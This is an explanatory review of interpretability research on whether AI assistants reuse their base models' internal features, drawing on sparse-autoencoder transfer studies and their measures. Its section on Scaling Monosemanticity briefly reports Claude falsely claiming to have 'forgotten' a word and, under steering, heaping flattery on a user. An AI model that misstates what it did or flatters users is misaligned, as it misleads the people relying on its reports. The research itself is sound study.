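# Do AI assistants reuse the internal representations of their base models? Evidence from sparse autoencoders

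## Base models, post-trained models and the sparse autoencoder

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is a large language model trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, want to know whether the assistant uses the concepts the model learned in pre-training or new ones formed in post-training. Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into parts a person can often interpret. An SAE trained on a model before post-training usually still works on the same model afterwards.

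### From text predictor to assistant

During pre-training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a document from the text before it. The documents include novels, news articles, programs and forum threads. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Predicting text well takes more than grammar, because a plausible continuation can depend on what the characters want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on the Alignment Science blog of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he secretly wants it himself. Marks, Lindsey and Olah use the word "personas" for the characters, real and fictional, that a base model learns to simulate in this way.

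A base model can serve as a crude assistant by writing the next "Assistant" turn in the transcript of a conversation with a user. An early recipe placed fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful assistant, before the user's request. Unlike prompting, post-training changes the model's weights. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) divides post-training methods into two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often label post-trained models "chat" or "instruct" models.

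Strictly speaking, the assistant is the character whose turns a post-trained model writes in a chat, and the model can still write other text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the line as if it were a metadata field in a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, instead of writing a poem.

### Features as directions

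Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream is a vector, and its value at one token and one layer is called an activation.

The separate numbers in an activation rarely mean much alone. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from two hypotheses about how networks store concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called a feature. A model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, by adding some amount of the bridge direction to the stream. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can hold far more features than its activations have dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room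 for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. Their overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. Templeton and colleagues consider this picture useful in practice but not well tested, and they think it quite plausible that some features are multidimensional shapes rather than single directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, then one can try to recover the set from many activations. An SAE attempts this with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give a baseline version that, with shorter symbols, reads:

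z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The units of the SAE are called latents. The vector z has one entry for each latent, and a latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, plus a fixed offset. Templeton and colleagues call the units features, but "latent" is a safer term because a unit may not match anything the model computes with.

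Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations. It pushes most activations to zero, and the constant λ sets its weight. Making every activation tiny and every direction correspondingly long would reduce the penalty to almost nothing without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to hold every direction to length one.

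Gao and colleagues prefer a version without the penalty:

z = TopK(E(x − b)),  L = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore directly chooses L0, the average number of active latents per token, instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

A toy example illustrates both versions. The model's activations have three dimensions, and the dictionary has four latents, each with a direction of length one. In this example, b is zero, and the encoder measures each latent along the same direction that the decoder uses. The concept names are invented. The activation to explain is x = (3, 1.28, 1.54).

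| Latent | Direction | Overlap with x | Activation, TopK (k = 2) | Activation, L1 (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Dilemma | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2 | 1.9 |
| French text | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Source code | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.57 | 0 | 0 |

With TopK, the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from x leaves (0, 0.08, −0.06), so the loss is 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01, compared with a squared length of 13.01 for x. The three numbers in x were hard to interpret, but they can now be described as dialogue with strength 3 and a dilemma with strength 2.

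Under the L1 loss, the same two activations would give a loss of 0.01 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.01. An offset c of −0.1 on every latent lowers them to 2.9 and 1.9, which raises the reconstruction error to 0.03 but reduces the total loss to 0.03 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 0.99. Training therefore produces activations that are slightly too small. This bias is called shrinkage, and Gao and colleagues list avoiding it as one of the advantages of TopK. A third design, the JumpReLU SAE, gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero.

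Real dictionaries are much larger and considerably less exact. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was at most 35 per cent. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never became active over 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

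These losses occur even on the model that supplied the training data. To test transfer fairly, researchers who apply a base model's dictionary unchanged to the post-trained model therefore need to compare the result with what an SAE trained on the post-trained model would achieve, rather than with perfect reconstruction. Perfect reconstruction would not prove much, because an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent per token could achieve it without revealing any structure, as Gao and colleagues point out.

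### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah state the claim of reuse most clearly in their February 2026 post. Under their persona selection model, pre-training gives a language model a probability distribution over personas, including hypotheses about the Assistant in a dialogue, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example pairs a prompt with an answer and raises the weight of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that answer. The result is still a distribution, so the content of a conversation can shift the Assistant's character further.

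They therefore predict that post-training "primarily affects which personas are selected rather than fundamentally restructuring the LLM's ...". The alternative they name is an Assistant "learned from scratch", with behaviours and internal representations unrelated to those of the personas in the pre-training text. This is a real possibility, because networks trained from random weights by reinforcement learning alone have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games. So rewards can produce competent goal-directed behaviour where there was no persona to select.

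Marks and colleagues still have several reasons to expect reuse. A base model has learned to simulate a great range of characters pursuing goals, and giving that machinery a new set of goals and traits is a small change. The post-training examples are also narrow, since nearly all are dialogues and they favour answers that a helpful and knowledgeable person could have written. Deep learning also probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms before forming new ones, much as evolution reshaped one forelimb skeleton into arms, wings and flippers. These are reasons to think that reuse would be easy to learn, but they don't show that it happened. Marks and colleagues also expect post-trained models to become less like their base models as developers scale up post-training.

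Marks and colleagues cite direct evidence from SAEs on whether post-trained models reuse their base models' representations. They say that SAEs typically transfer well from a pre-trained model to a post-trained one, citing the post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane et al., 2024), *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), He et al. (2024) and section 7.6 of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model). *Gemma Scope* presents a large collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Most were trained on the base versions, with a set for the instruction-tuned 9B model for comparison. Marks and colleagues warn that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones.

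In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues state that post-training can teach new capabilities, which makes their account harder to refute than the phrase about vocabulary suggests. For instance, no persona in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it. A single new feature is therefore no counterexample, but a large body of new features that produced much of the Assistant's behaviour would count against their account. They concede that they have no good way yet to judge how much new learning occurs or what kind it is.

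### Four meanings of "reuse"

The statement that an assistant "reuses" its base model's representations can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different test.

1. The same directions exist. The directions that make up the base model's activations also make up those of the post-trained model. Reconstruction with a transferred dictionary tests this.
2. The directions carry the same meaning. A latent becomes active on the same kinds of text in both models. To check this, one runs both models on identical text and compares which latents fire, and how strongly.
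3. They have the same causal role. Adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, changes the behaviour of both models in the same way. Researchers call such an intervention steering.
4. Little new is added. Beyond the shared directions, the post-trained model has few of its own. This requires a search for what the base dictionary lacks.

None of these guarantees the next. In the toy example, the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) could stand for dilemmas in the base model and for requests that call for a refusal in the post-trained one. The dictionary would reconstruct both models' activations equally well, but the label "dilemma" would be wrong for the post-trained model. A direction can also have the same meaning in both models but a different causal role. Templeton and colleagues found that features for emotion and for dangerous AI were active when users asked Claude about itself, and warned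 that the model might need the emotion features just to state that it has no emotions.

Reconstruction is also a weak test for new features. Suppose post-training adds a feature that the base dictionary misses entirely, and that this feature is as strong as "dilemma" in the example, which contributed 2² = 4 to the squared length of the activation. If the new feature fires on one token in a thousand, missing it raises the average squared error by 0.004. That is about 0.03 per cent of a typical squared length of 13, too little to notice in an overall score, even though the feature might determine whether the model refuses a request.

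*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers detected emotional content as accurately in the activations of base models as in those of instruction-tuned models, although alignment training had restructured the geometry of the representations. This supports the persona selection model, because the information was present before post-training. However, equal accuracy doesn't show whether the information lay along the same directions before and after.

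Whether post-training creates new features may depend on the kind of post-training. Marks and colleagues cite *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) as finding that under 1 per cent of features are specific to the post-trained model. By contrast, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning of Qwen models produced many strongly model-specific features, while reinforcement learning mostly reweighted shared ones.

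Marks and colleagues switch between these meanings. They write that features "continue to represent similar concepts", which is a claim about what the features mean, but the SAE transfer they cite as support bears most directly on the features' directions. The claim that post-training selects a persona also requires persona features to have a causal role, because a feature that no longer influenced the output could not affect which persona the model adopts.

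### Reuse across stages and reuse across contexts

"Reuse" can also refer to two different comparisons. One is between the base model and the post-trained model. The other is within a single model, between its activations when it writes the assistant's turns and its activations when it processes a story about somebody else. Either kind of reuse could occur without the other. Post-training might leave every feature unchanged while the assistant's turns activate only features that stories never do, such as those for technical manuals. Or the assistant and the characters in stories might share features that post-training had changed for both.

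Anthropic's *Assistant axis* raises both questions about a single direction, which separates assistant-like roles such as consultant and analyst from roles such as ghost and hermit. The paper compares contexts when it finds that the assistant and the ghost lie along one line. It had to examine the base models separately to answer the question about stages, which is whether post-training created that line.

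*Scaling Monosemanticity* compares one model's latents across contexts, not across stages of training. Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained their SAEs on text resembling the pre-training data, without any dialogues in the Human/Assistant format of Claude's post-training, but the latents still fired in such dialogues. In one experiment, the user asked the model to "forget" a word, which a transformer cannot do, and the model claimed to have done so. Just before its answer, a latent for internal conflict was active, which also fires on text about people torn over a decision. When the researchers held that latent at twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget.

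Other latents gave similar results. One is active on flattery in ordinary text, including toasts to the Emperor Nero. Setting it to five times its maximum activation made Claude heap praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Another represents dialogue and the notion of an assistant, and was active on a wide range of Human/Assistant prompts. Setting it to minus two times its maximum made the model drop the assistant persona and answer more like a person.

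Within one model, then, the assistant's turns and other people's stories share directions that have a recognisable meaning and affect behaviour. Marks and colleagues treat this sharing as the most important form of reuse for their account. However, the SAE's training text biases the result towards overlap. An SAE trained without Human/Assistant dialogues is unlikely to learn a latent for a direction that is active only in them, so nearly all its latents will fire on ordinary text. The choice of training text therefore accounts for part of the overlap, but not for the effects of steering.

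These experiments allow only an inference about which stage of training produced the features. Templeton and colleagues argue, plausibly, that pre-training on varied text should produce such features anyway, because that text contains many stories about betrayal, sycophancy and killer robots. But every activation in the steering experiments came from weights that post-training had already changed. A latent for flattery in those weights could be an unchanged feature from pre-training, a pre-training feature that now activates on a different range of inputs, or a new feature. Distinguishing these possibilities requires activations from the base model.

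## Reconstructing a post-trained model's activations with a base model's dictionary

The simplest way to compare a base model with its post-trained version is to run the base model's SAE on the post-trained model's activations. If post-training left the base model's directions in place, this SAE should reconstruct those activations almost as well as an SAE trained on them. Studies since 2024 have mostly found that it does, but the size of the gap between the two SAEs depends heavily on how reconstruction is measured.

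### The swap test and its measures

The test runs as follows:

1. Train an SAE on activations from one layer of the base model.
2. Run the post-trained model on some text and record its activation x at the same layer for every token.
3. Pass each x through the base model's SAE to obtain the reconstruction x̂, and count the active latents.
4. Put x̂ in place of x, let the remaining layers run, and measure how well the model predicts the next token.
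5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with an SAE trained on the post-trained model, as a reference.

The count in step 3 gives L0. An SAE can usually reconstruct activations better with more active latents, so a comparison between two SAEs is fair only at a similar L0.

The quality of the reconstruction itself is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − μ‖²

Here μ is the average activation. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and 100 per cent means that the SAE does no better than predicting μ for every token. FVU can exceed 100 per cent. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU. Definitions vary, and some papers, such as *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), divide by the mean of ‖x‖² rather than the mean of ‖x − μ‖². Suppose that activations have an average squared length of 13, of which the mean activation accounts for 9,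 and that the SAE's average squared error is 1. The FVU is then 1/(13 − 9), or 25 per cent, but the other formula gives 1/13, or about 8 per cent.

Step 4 measures how much worse the model's predictions become. A language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The loss increase is the loss with x̂ in place minus the loss with x. An increase of 0.10 means the probability of the correct token falls by about a tenth, on geometric average. Lieberum and colleagues treat the loss increase as their main measure and FVU as secondary, because FVU doesn't measure whether an error affects the output.

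Researchers often convert the loss increase into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal loss, H_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. A score of 100 per cent means that the reconstruction did not increase the loss, and a score of zero means that it increased the loss as much as zeroing the activations did. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the same formula.

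### The first results

Kissane and colleagues ran the swap test in 2024 on three pairs of open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, each with its chat or instruct version. They trained one SAE on each model, at a middle layer of the residual stream. The training text was the Pile, a large collection of varied documents. Mistral's two SAEs had about 131,000 latents each and were costly to make, at 800 million tokens of training. The evaluation used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile without any chat formatting, and it left out a small number of tokens with abnormally long activations. For Mistral they found:

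| SAE trained on | Model tested | L0 | Normal loss | Loss with SAE | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |

With zeroed activations, the loss was 10.37. The base SAE in the chat model recovers (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85 per cent, of the loss. The chat model's own SAE recovers 99.01 per cent, which is almost the same on this measure. Kissane and colleagues concluded that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar.

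Loss recovered is a generous measure, though, because it compares the SAE with zeroing the activations. With its activations zeroed, Mistral does no better than guessing uniformly among its 32,000 tokens, which gives a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37. An SAE that raised the loss by a full point, ten times as much as the base SAE did, would still score 88 per cent. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the zero baseline is very unrealistic and suggest expressing the increase in loss as lost pre-training compute, as Gao and colleagues did for their GPT-4 dictionary.

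The base SAE looks worse on explained variance than on loss recovered. It explains 60.9 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations, against 69.2 per cent for the chat SAE, so it leaves about a quarter more unexplained. It also uses more active latents, 126 against 101. It raises the loss by 0.10, against 0.08 for the chat SAE, which suggests that it damages the predictions somewhat more. So some of the disagreement between the measures comes from the very large denominator in loss recovered.

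In Qwen 1.5, the base SAE did better than the chat model's own SAE on loss but worse on explained variance. It raised the chat model's loss by 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the chat SAE, but explained only 59.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 76.1 per cent. The two SAEs evidently made different kinds of errors, and much of what the base SAE missed must have mattered little for predicting the next token, at least on the Pile. Loss is also an easier test to pass than explained variance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with directions frozen at random values matched trained ones on loss but explained only 27 to 43 per cent of the variance, compared with 81 per cent for the trained SAEs.

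For Mistral, transfer from chat to base worked less well than transfer from base to chat. The chat SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE, and explained 15.5 points less variance. This is odd if post-training mostly keeps old features and adds a few, because the chat model's dictionary should then contain nearly everything the base model uses. For Qwen, transfer from chat to base worked better. Its chat SAE lost only 4.5 points of explained variance in the base model, while its base SAE lost 16.9 points in the chat model.

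The asymmetry between the two swaps may simply reflect how many latents fired, so it is weak evidence about which model has more features. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs with an L1 penalty, which lets the number of active latents (L0) change with the input. In both model families, the swap that lost less variance had a higher L0 than the model's own SAE (126 compared with 101 in Mistral, 44 compared with 22 in Qwen), and the swap that lost more variance had a lower L0.

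Chat models mostly answer requests, so documents from the Pile are not an ideal test. Kissane and colleagues also had Mistral's instruct version answer about 50 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. On the model's own answers, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.33 and explained 49.7 per cent of the variance, while the chat SAE raised the loss by 0.30 and explained 54.4 per cent. The gap is narrower than on the Pile, mainly because the chat SAE did worse on dialogue, which neither SAE was trained on.

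Loss isn't informative on the users' instructions, because post-training teaches a model to write answers and doesn't train it to predict what users will type. Swapping the base SAE into Qwen's chat model lowered the loss on user prompts from 4.20 to 3.69, while the chat model's own SAE raised it to 6.55. The lower loss may only mean that the base SAE pulled the model back towards its base version, which was better at predicting arbitrary text.

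### Outlying tokens, Gemma v1 and a cheap repair

The tokens that Kissane and colleagues left out have activations many times longer than usual. They made up less than 1 per cent of tokens in every model, and about 0.2 per cent in Mistral. Most were the special token that marks the start of a text, and many of the others were newlines or fell within the first ten positions. A base SAE reconstructs their activations very badly in the chat model. Including them lowered the explained variance in Mistral's instruct version from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent and raised the average squared error more than five-hundredfold. In Qwen's chat model, explained variance fell to −160 per cent.

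Squared error exaggerates this problem, because even a modest relative error is very large in absolute terms when the vector has a very large norm. The model's predictions were less affected, with the loss increase in Mistral going from 0.10 to 0.14. Still, a handful of tokens can dominate the average error, which makes it a poor measure of reconstruction on the other 99 per cent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore computes a second "content" FVU, which leaves out the direction along which the activations vary most. The transfer studies drop the tokens instead. That is reasonable for a question about ordinary concepts, but it means that their headline figures don't cover everything the model computes.

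On Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE failed to reconstruct the chat model's activations even without the outliers. It raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Loss recovered was only 25 per cent, and explained variance was −1,499 per cent. When the chat SAE was applied to the base model, almost 7,000 latents fired on an average token and the loss reached 98. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the base and chat models' weights, which is far larger than in other such pairs. This explanation is plausible, but one failing model is not enough to demonstrate it.

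The failure on Gemma's chat version shows that a base model's dictionary does not fit every related model, which makes the good scores for Mistral and Qwen informative. But it does not show that Gemma's chat version has many new concepts. An SAE that only lacked some of the model's directions would leave them out of its reconstruction, and its FVU should stay at or below about 100 per cent. An FVU of 1,599 per cent means that the SAE's reconstruction included large components that were not in the model's activations. A general shift or rescaling of the activations could cause this even if the model still used every old feature.

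Kissane and colleagues then tried to repair Mistral's transferred base SAE by training it further on 5 million activations from the instruct model. The text again came from the Pile, but this time they included the outlying tokens. The table compares the repaired SAE with the original base SAE and with the one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

| SAE used in Mistral's instruct version | L0 | Loss increase | Variance explained |
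|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base SAE after 5 million more tokens | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Trained from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

With less than 1 per cent as much training, the repaired SAE came within 4 points of the SAE trained for the post-trained model and used fewer latents. On Qwen, repair with 2.5 million tokens brought explained variance to 74.2 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for an SAE trained from scratch. No repair was attempted on the Gemma SAE.

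The repair took little training, which suggests that the base dictionary was already close to one that fits the chat model. This is weaker evidence of reuse than if the dictionary had transferred unchanged, since further training can move its directions and replace a few of them altogether. Kissane and colleagues didn't measure how far the directions moved or whether the latents kept their meanings.

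### Larger dictionary collections

The first tests covered one layer per model. Later in 2024, two teams that had trained SAEs on every layer of a base model checked whether those SAEs also worked on the post-trained version.

Lieberum and colleagues compared their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs they trained on its instruction-tuned version. They trained the latter on ordinary pre-training documents, adding the formatting of a user's turn before each one and the opening of the model's reply after it. They tested both sets on 1,024 answers that the instruction-tuned model wrote to prompts from the data Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The base SAEs increased the loss on these answers only slightly more than the SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. The gap in FVU was larger. Base SAEs also transferred well for Gemma 2 2B, so the failure seen with Gemma v1 does not extend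 to the whole Gemma family.

Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning "re-weights" old features and adds some new chat-specific features that have little influence on the next token. The base SAE would miss the new features, which would raise FVU but barely change the loss. This explanation is close to the later hypothesis of feature drift, under which post-training mainly changes when existing features fire.

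The pattern could also arise without any new features, if post-training slightly rotated the old directions. If a feature's direction turns by an angle θ, the old direction can capture all but a share sin²θ of its squared length. Rotating every feature by about 16 degrees would leave roughly 8 per cent of the variance unexplained, which is the size of the gap that Kissane and colleagues found in Mistral. The loss could stay low in this case as well. FVU combines the error from rotated old features with the error from missing new ones, so it can't distinguish between them.

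A simple change of scale seems less likely to be the cause. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the instruction-tuned model's activations to the average length of the base model's, and the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction got very slightly worse. Their reference SAEs were trained on documents placed in the user's turn and never on answers the assistant wrote, so they too may lack features specific to those answers. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

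He et al. tested every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using TopK SAEs they had trained on the base version with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents and an L0 of 50. They ran the instruct version on 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and applied the 64 residual-stream SAEs to its activations. They found no significant rise in L0 or in the loss increase at any layer except the last, just before the model's final normalisation. They did not investigate that exception.

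At layer 15, the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the instruct model, with the same L0. He and colleagues caution against reading this as a better fit, since predicting chat text may be more robust to errors in the activations. The same caution applies to their overall result. For this test they report L0 and loss increase, the measures on which transfer looks best, and they had no SAE trained on the instruct model for comparison. *Llama Scope* therefore shows that reconstruction with the base dictionary largely preserves the instruct model's predictions across nearly all of its depth, but not how much of the model's activations the dictionary misses.

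### Training for code and mathematics

Instruction tuning is a broad and often fairly light form of post-training. In the 2024 post *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues studied two more specialised models: a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, and MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They took existing SAEs for the base models and ran about 256,000 tokens of each SAE's original training text through each base model and its fine-tuned version. They removed outlying activations when computing loss and explained variance. They also measured the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations on the same tokens, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

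| Model | L0 | Loss increase | Variance explained | Mean similarity to base activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 83 | 0.15 | 68% | |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.96 |
| Gemma v1 2B, base | 54 | 0.51 | 97% | |
| Gemma v1 2B, code | 85 | 4.21 | −1,027% | 0.67 |

The mathematics model follows the same pattern as the chat models. The loss increase barely changes, but the base SAE explains 10 percentage points less variance. Transfer to the code model fails completely. This failure can't be attributed to the Python training, because the model descends from Gemma's instruct version, on which transfer had already failed. The test was also relatively easy because it used general text, so it doesn't show whether the dictionaries work when the models process mathematics or code.

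Kutsyk and colleagues also correlated the activations of about 1,000 latents in each pair's base model with the same latents' activations in the fine-tuned model. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, but about a tenth of the Gemma latents had correlations above 0.8. Some latents may therefore activate on the same inputs even in a model that the SAE cannot reconstruct, although they warn that this could be noise and did not check what the latents respond to.

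Soon after publication, they withdrew a further conclusion, that the features had kept their effects after fine-tuning. They had multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for possible next tokens, and found nearly the same scores in both Gemma models. But they took the direction from the same SAE both times, so the match showed only that fine-tuning had hardly changed the output matrix. The calculation assumed that the fine-tuned model still used that direction, which was what they needed to test.

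### Separating the text from the model

When a base SAE does worse on a chat model that is writing answers, both the model and the text have changed. Only the change of model is relevant to what post-training did. A base SAE trained on web pages and books might reconstruct activations on dialogues poorly even in the base model.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, changed one thing at a time. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. In each they picked layers at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of the model's depth. They trained base SAEs with 65,536 latents on 2 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a general pre-training dataset. They used the TopK design with k = 100, so L0 could not drift as it had in the Mistral and Qwen tests. For chat text they used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection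 of a million conversations with chatbots, and they trained SAEs on the chat models with this text as a reference. The approximate results across models were:

| SAE trained on | Model tested | Text | FVU compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, general text | Base | General | |
| Base model, general text | Base | Chats | 5 points higher |
| Base model, general text | Chat | Chats | 2 to 3 points higher |
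| Chat model, chats | Chat | Chats | 9 points lower |

Most of the deterioration therefore already occurs with the base model. The base SAE loses about 5 points when it reconstructs the base model's activations on chats, and only 2 to 3 more when it reconstructs the chat model's. This is the best evidence so far that the base model's directions remain adequate after post-training, and it uses FVU, the stricter measure.

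The 9-point gap in the last row may reflect the training text as well as post-training, because the reference SAE was trained on chats and on the chat model, while the transferred SAE was trained on neither. Separating the two effects would require training an SAE on the base model with chat text and then moving it to the chat model. If that SAE closed most of the gap, the base model would already have had the missing directions, and its dictionary would have lacked them because general documents don't use them. Galichin and colleagues did not include this comparison. They also trained the reference SAEs on a quarter as many tokens as the base SAEs, so the gap might have been larger had the reference SAEs been fully trained.

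Changing the model also lowers the explained variance by less here than in earlier work. In that work, on the same text from the Pile, Mistral's base SAE explained 68.1 per cent of the variance in the base model and 60.9 per cent in the instruct model, a drop of 7 points. The drop was 15 points for Qwen 1.5 and 10 for the mathematics version of Mistral. Some of the difference may come from the older SAEs, whose L0 could vary. The kind of text could matter too, because Galichin and colleagues measured the effect of changing the model only on chats. Until someone runs both designs on the same models, their estimate of 2 to 3 points applies only to chats and the models they tested.

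### Why Qwen2.5 barely degrades

In both Qwen2.5 models, the base SAEs lost very little in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the substantial amount of conversation data in Qwen's pre-training, which made the change from base to chat version smaller.

This would explain why changing the model had little effect, since post-training would have had less to change. It explains less well why changing the text had little effect. The SAEs for Qwen were trained on the same general documents as those for Gemma and Llama, so their training didn't prepare them any better for conversations. To explain the second result too, a base model trained on many conversations would have to represent them with much the same features as ordinary prose. That is possible, but the swap test doesn't show it.

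The measure could also be responsible. If a few activations with very large norms accounted for most of the variance in Qwen2.5, an SAE could score well by reconstructing those and little else, and its score would hardly change with the text or the model. Galichin and colleagues excluded the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, but in the chat version of the older Qwen 1.5, 71 per cent of the outlying activations fell on other tokens near the start, which such a filter would keep. Computing the content FVU from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* for the transferred SAEs would test this.

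If the pre-training explanation is right, Qwen2.5's base model may have learned features for the assistant from the many conversations with AI assistants in its pre-training data. Good transfer would then show that the chat model reuses its base model's features, but not whether a model can build an assistant out of the characters in novels and forum threads. The persona selection model predicts reuse whether the features come from those conversations or those characters. Models with few assistant conversations in their pre-training data would be a better test, but there is usually too little public information about that data to identify them.

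### Newer dictionaries

The largest dictionary release since then relies on base-model SAEs transferring to chat models. Google DeepMind (2025) published it on 19 December 2025, with SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started each SAE for the instruction-tuned models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, from the corresponding base model's SAE. They then continued training it on answers that the chat model had written to prompts from two public datasets. They cite Kissane and colleagues as grounds for expecting that few latents would need replacing, and report that starting from the base model's SAE made training faster and more stable.

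Their evaluation covers sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability, but it doesn't test an unmodified base SAE on a chat model or compare against a chat SAE trained from scratch. The release therefore adds a practical endorsement but no new measurement. An SAE that starts from the base dictionary will tend to keep its directions wherever they are good enough, so part of any close match that later studies find between the latents for Gemma 3's base and chat versions will come from how McDougall and colleagues trained them. The shared starting point makes it easier to follow a latent from the base model to the chat model, which was one of its purposes, but an independent test of reuse needs dictionaries initialized separately.

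In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on diffusion language models, which start from masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They applied SAEs from the base version of one such model, Dream-7B, to its instruction-tuned version and concluded that the features are stable during post-training. The SAEs transferred at the tested layers from 1 to 23, and the loss figures diverged only at layer 27, the deepest layer tested.

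Loss is an even less reliable measure of reconstruction quality in these models than in ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues found that replacing an early layer's activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction could reduce the loss, so a small loss increase after a swap does not rule out a fairly poor reconstruction. They also use the mean of ‖x‖² as the denominator of explained variance, as in *Llama Scope*, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Kissane and colleagues or Galichin and colleagues.

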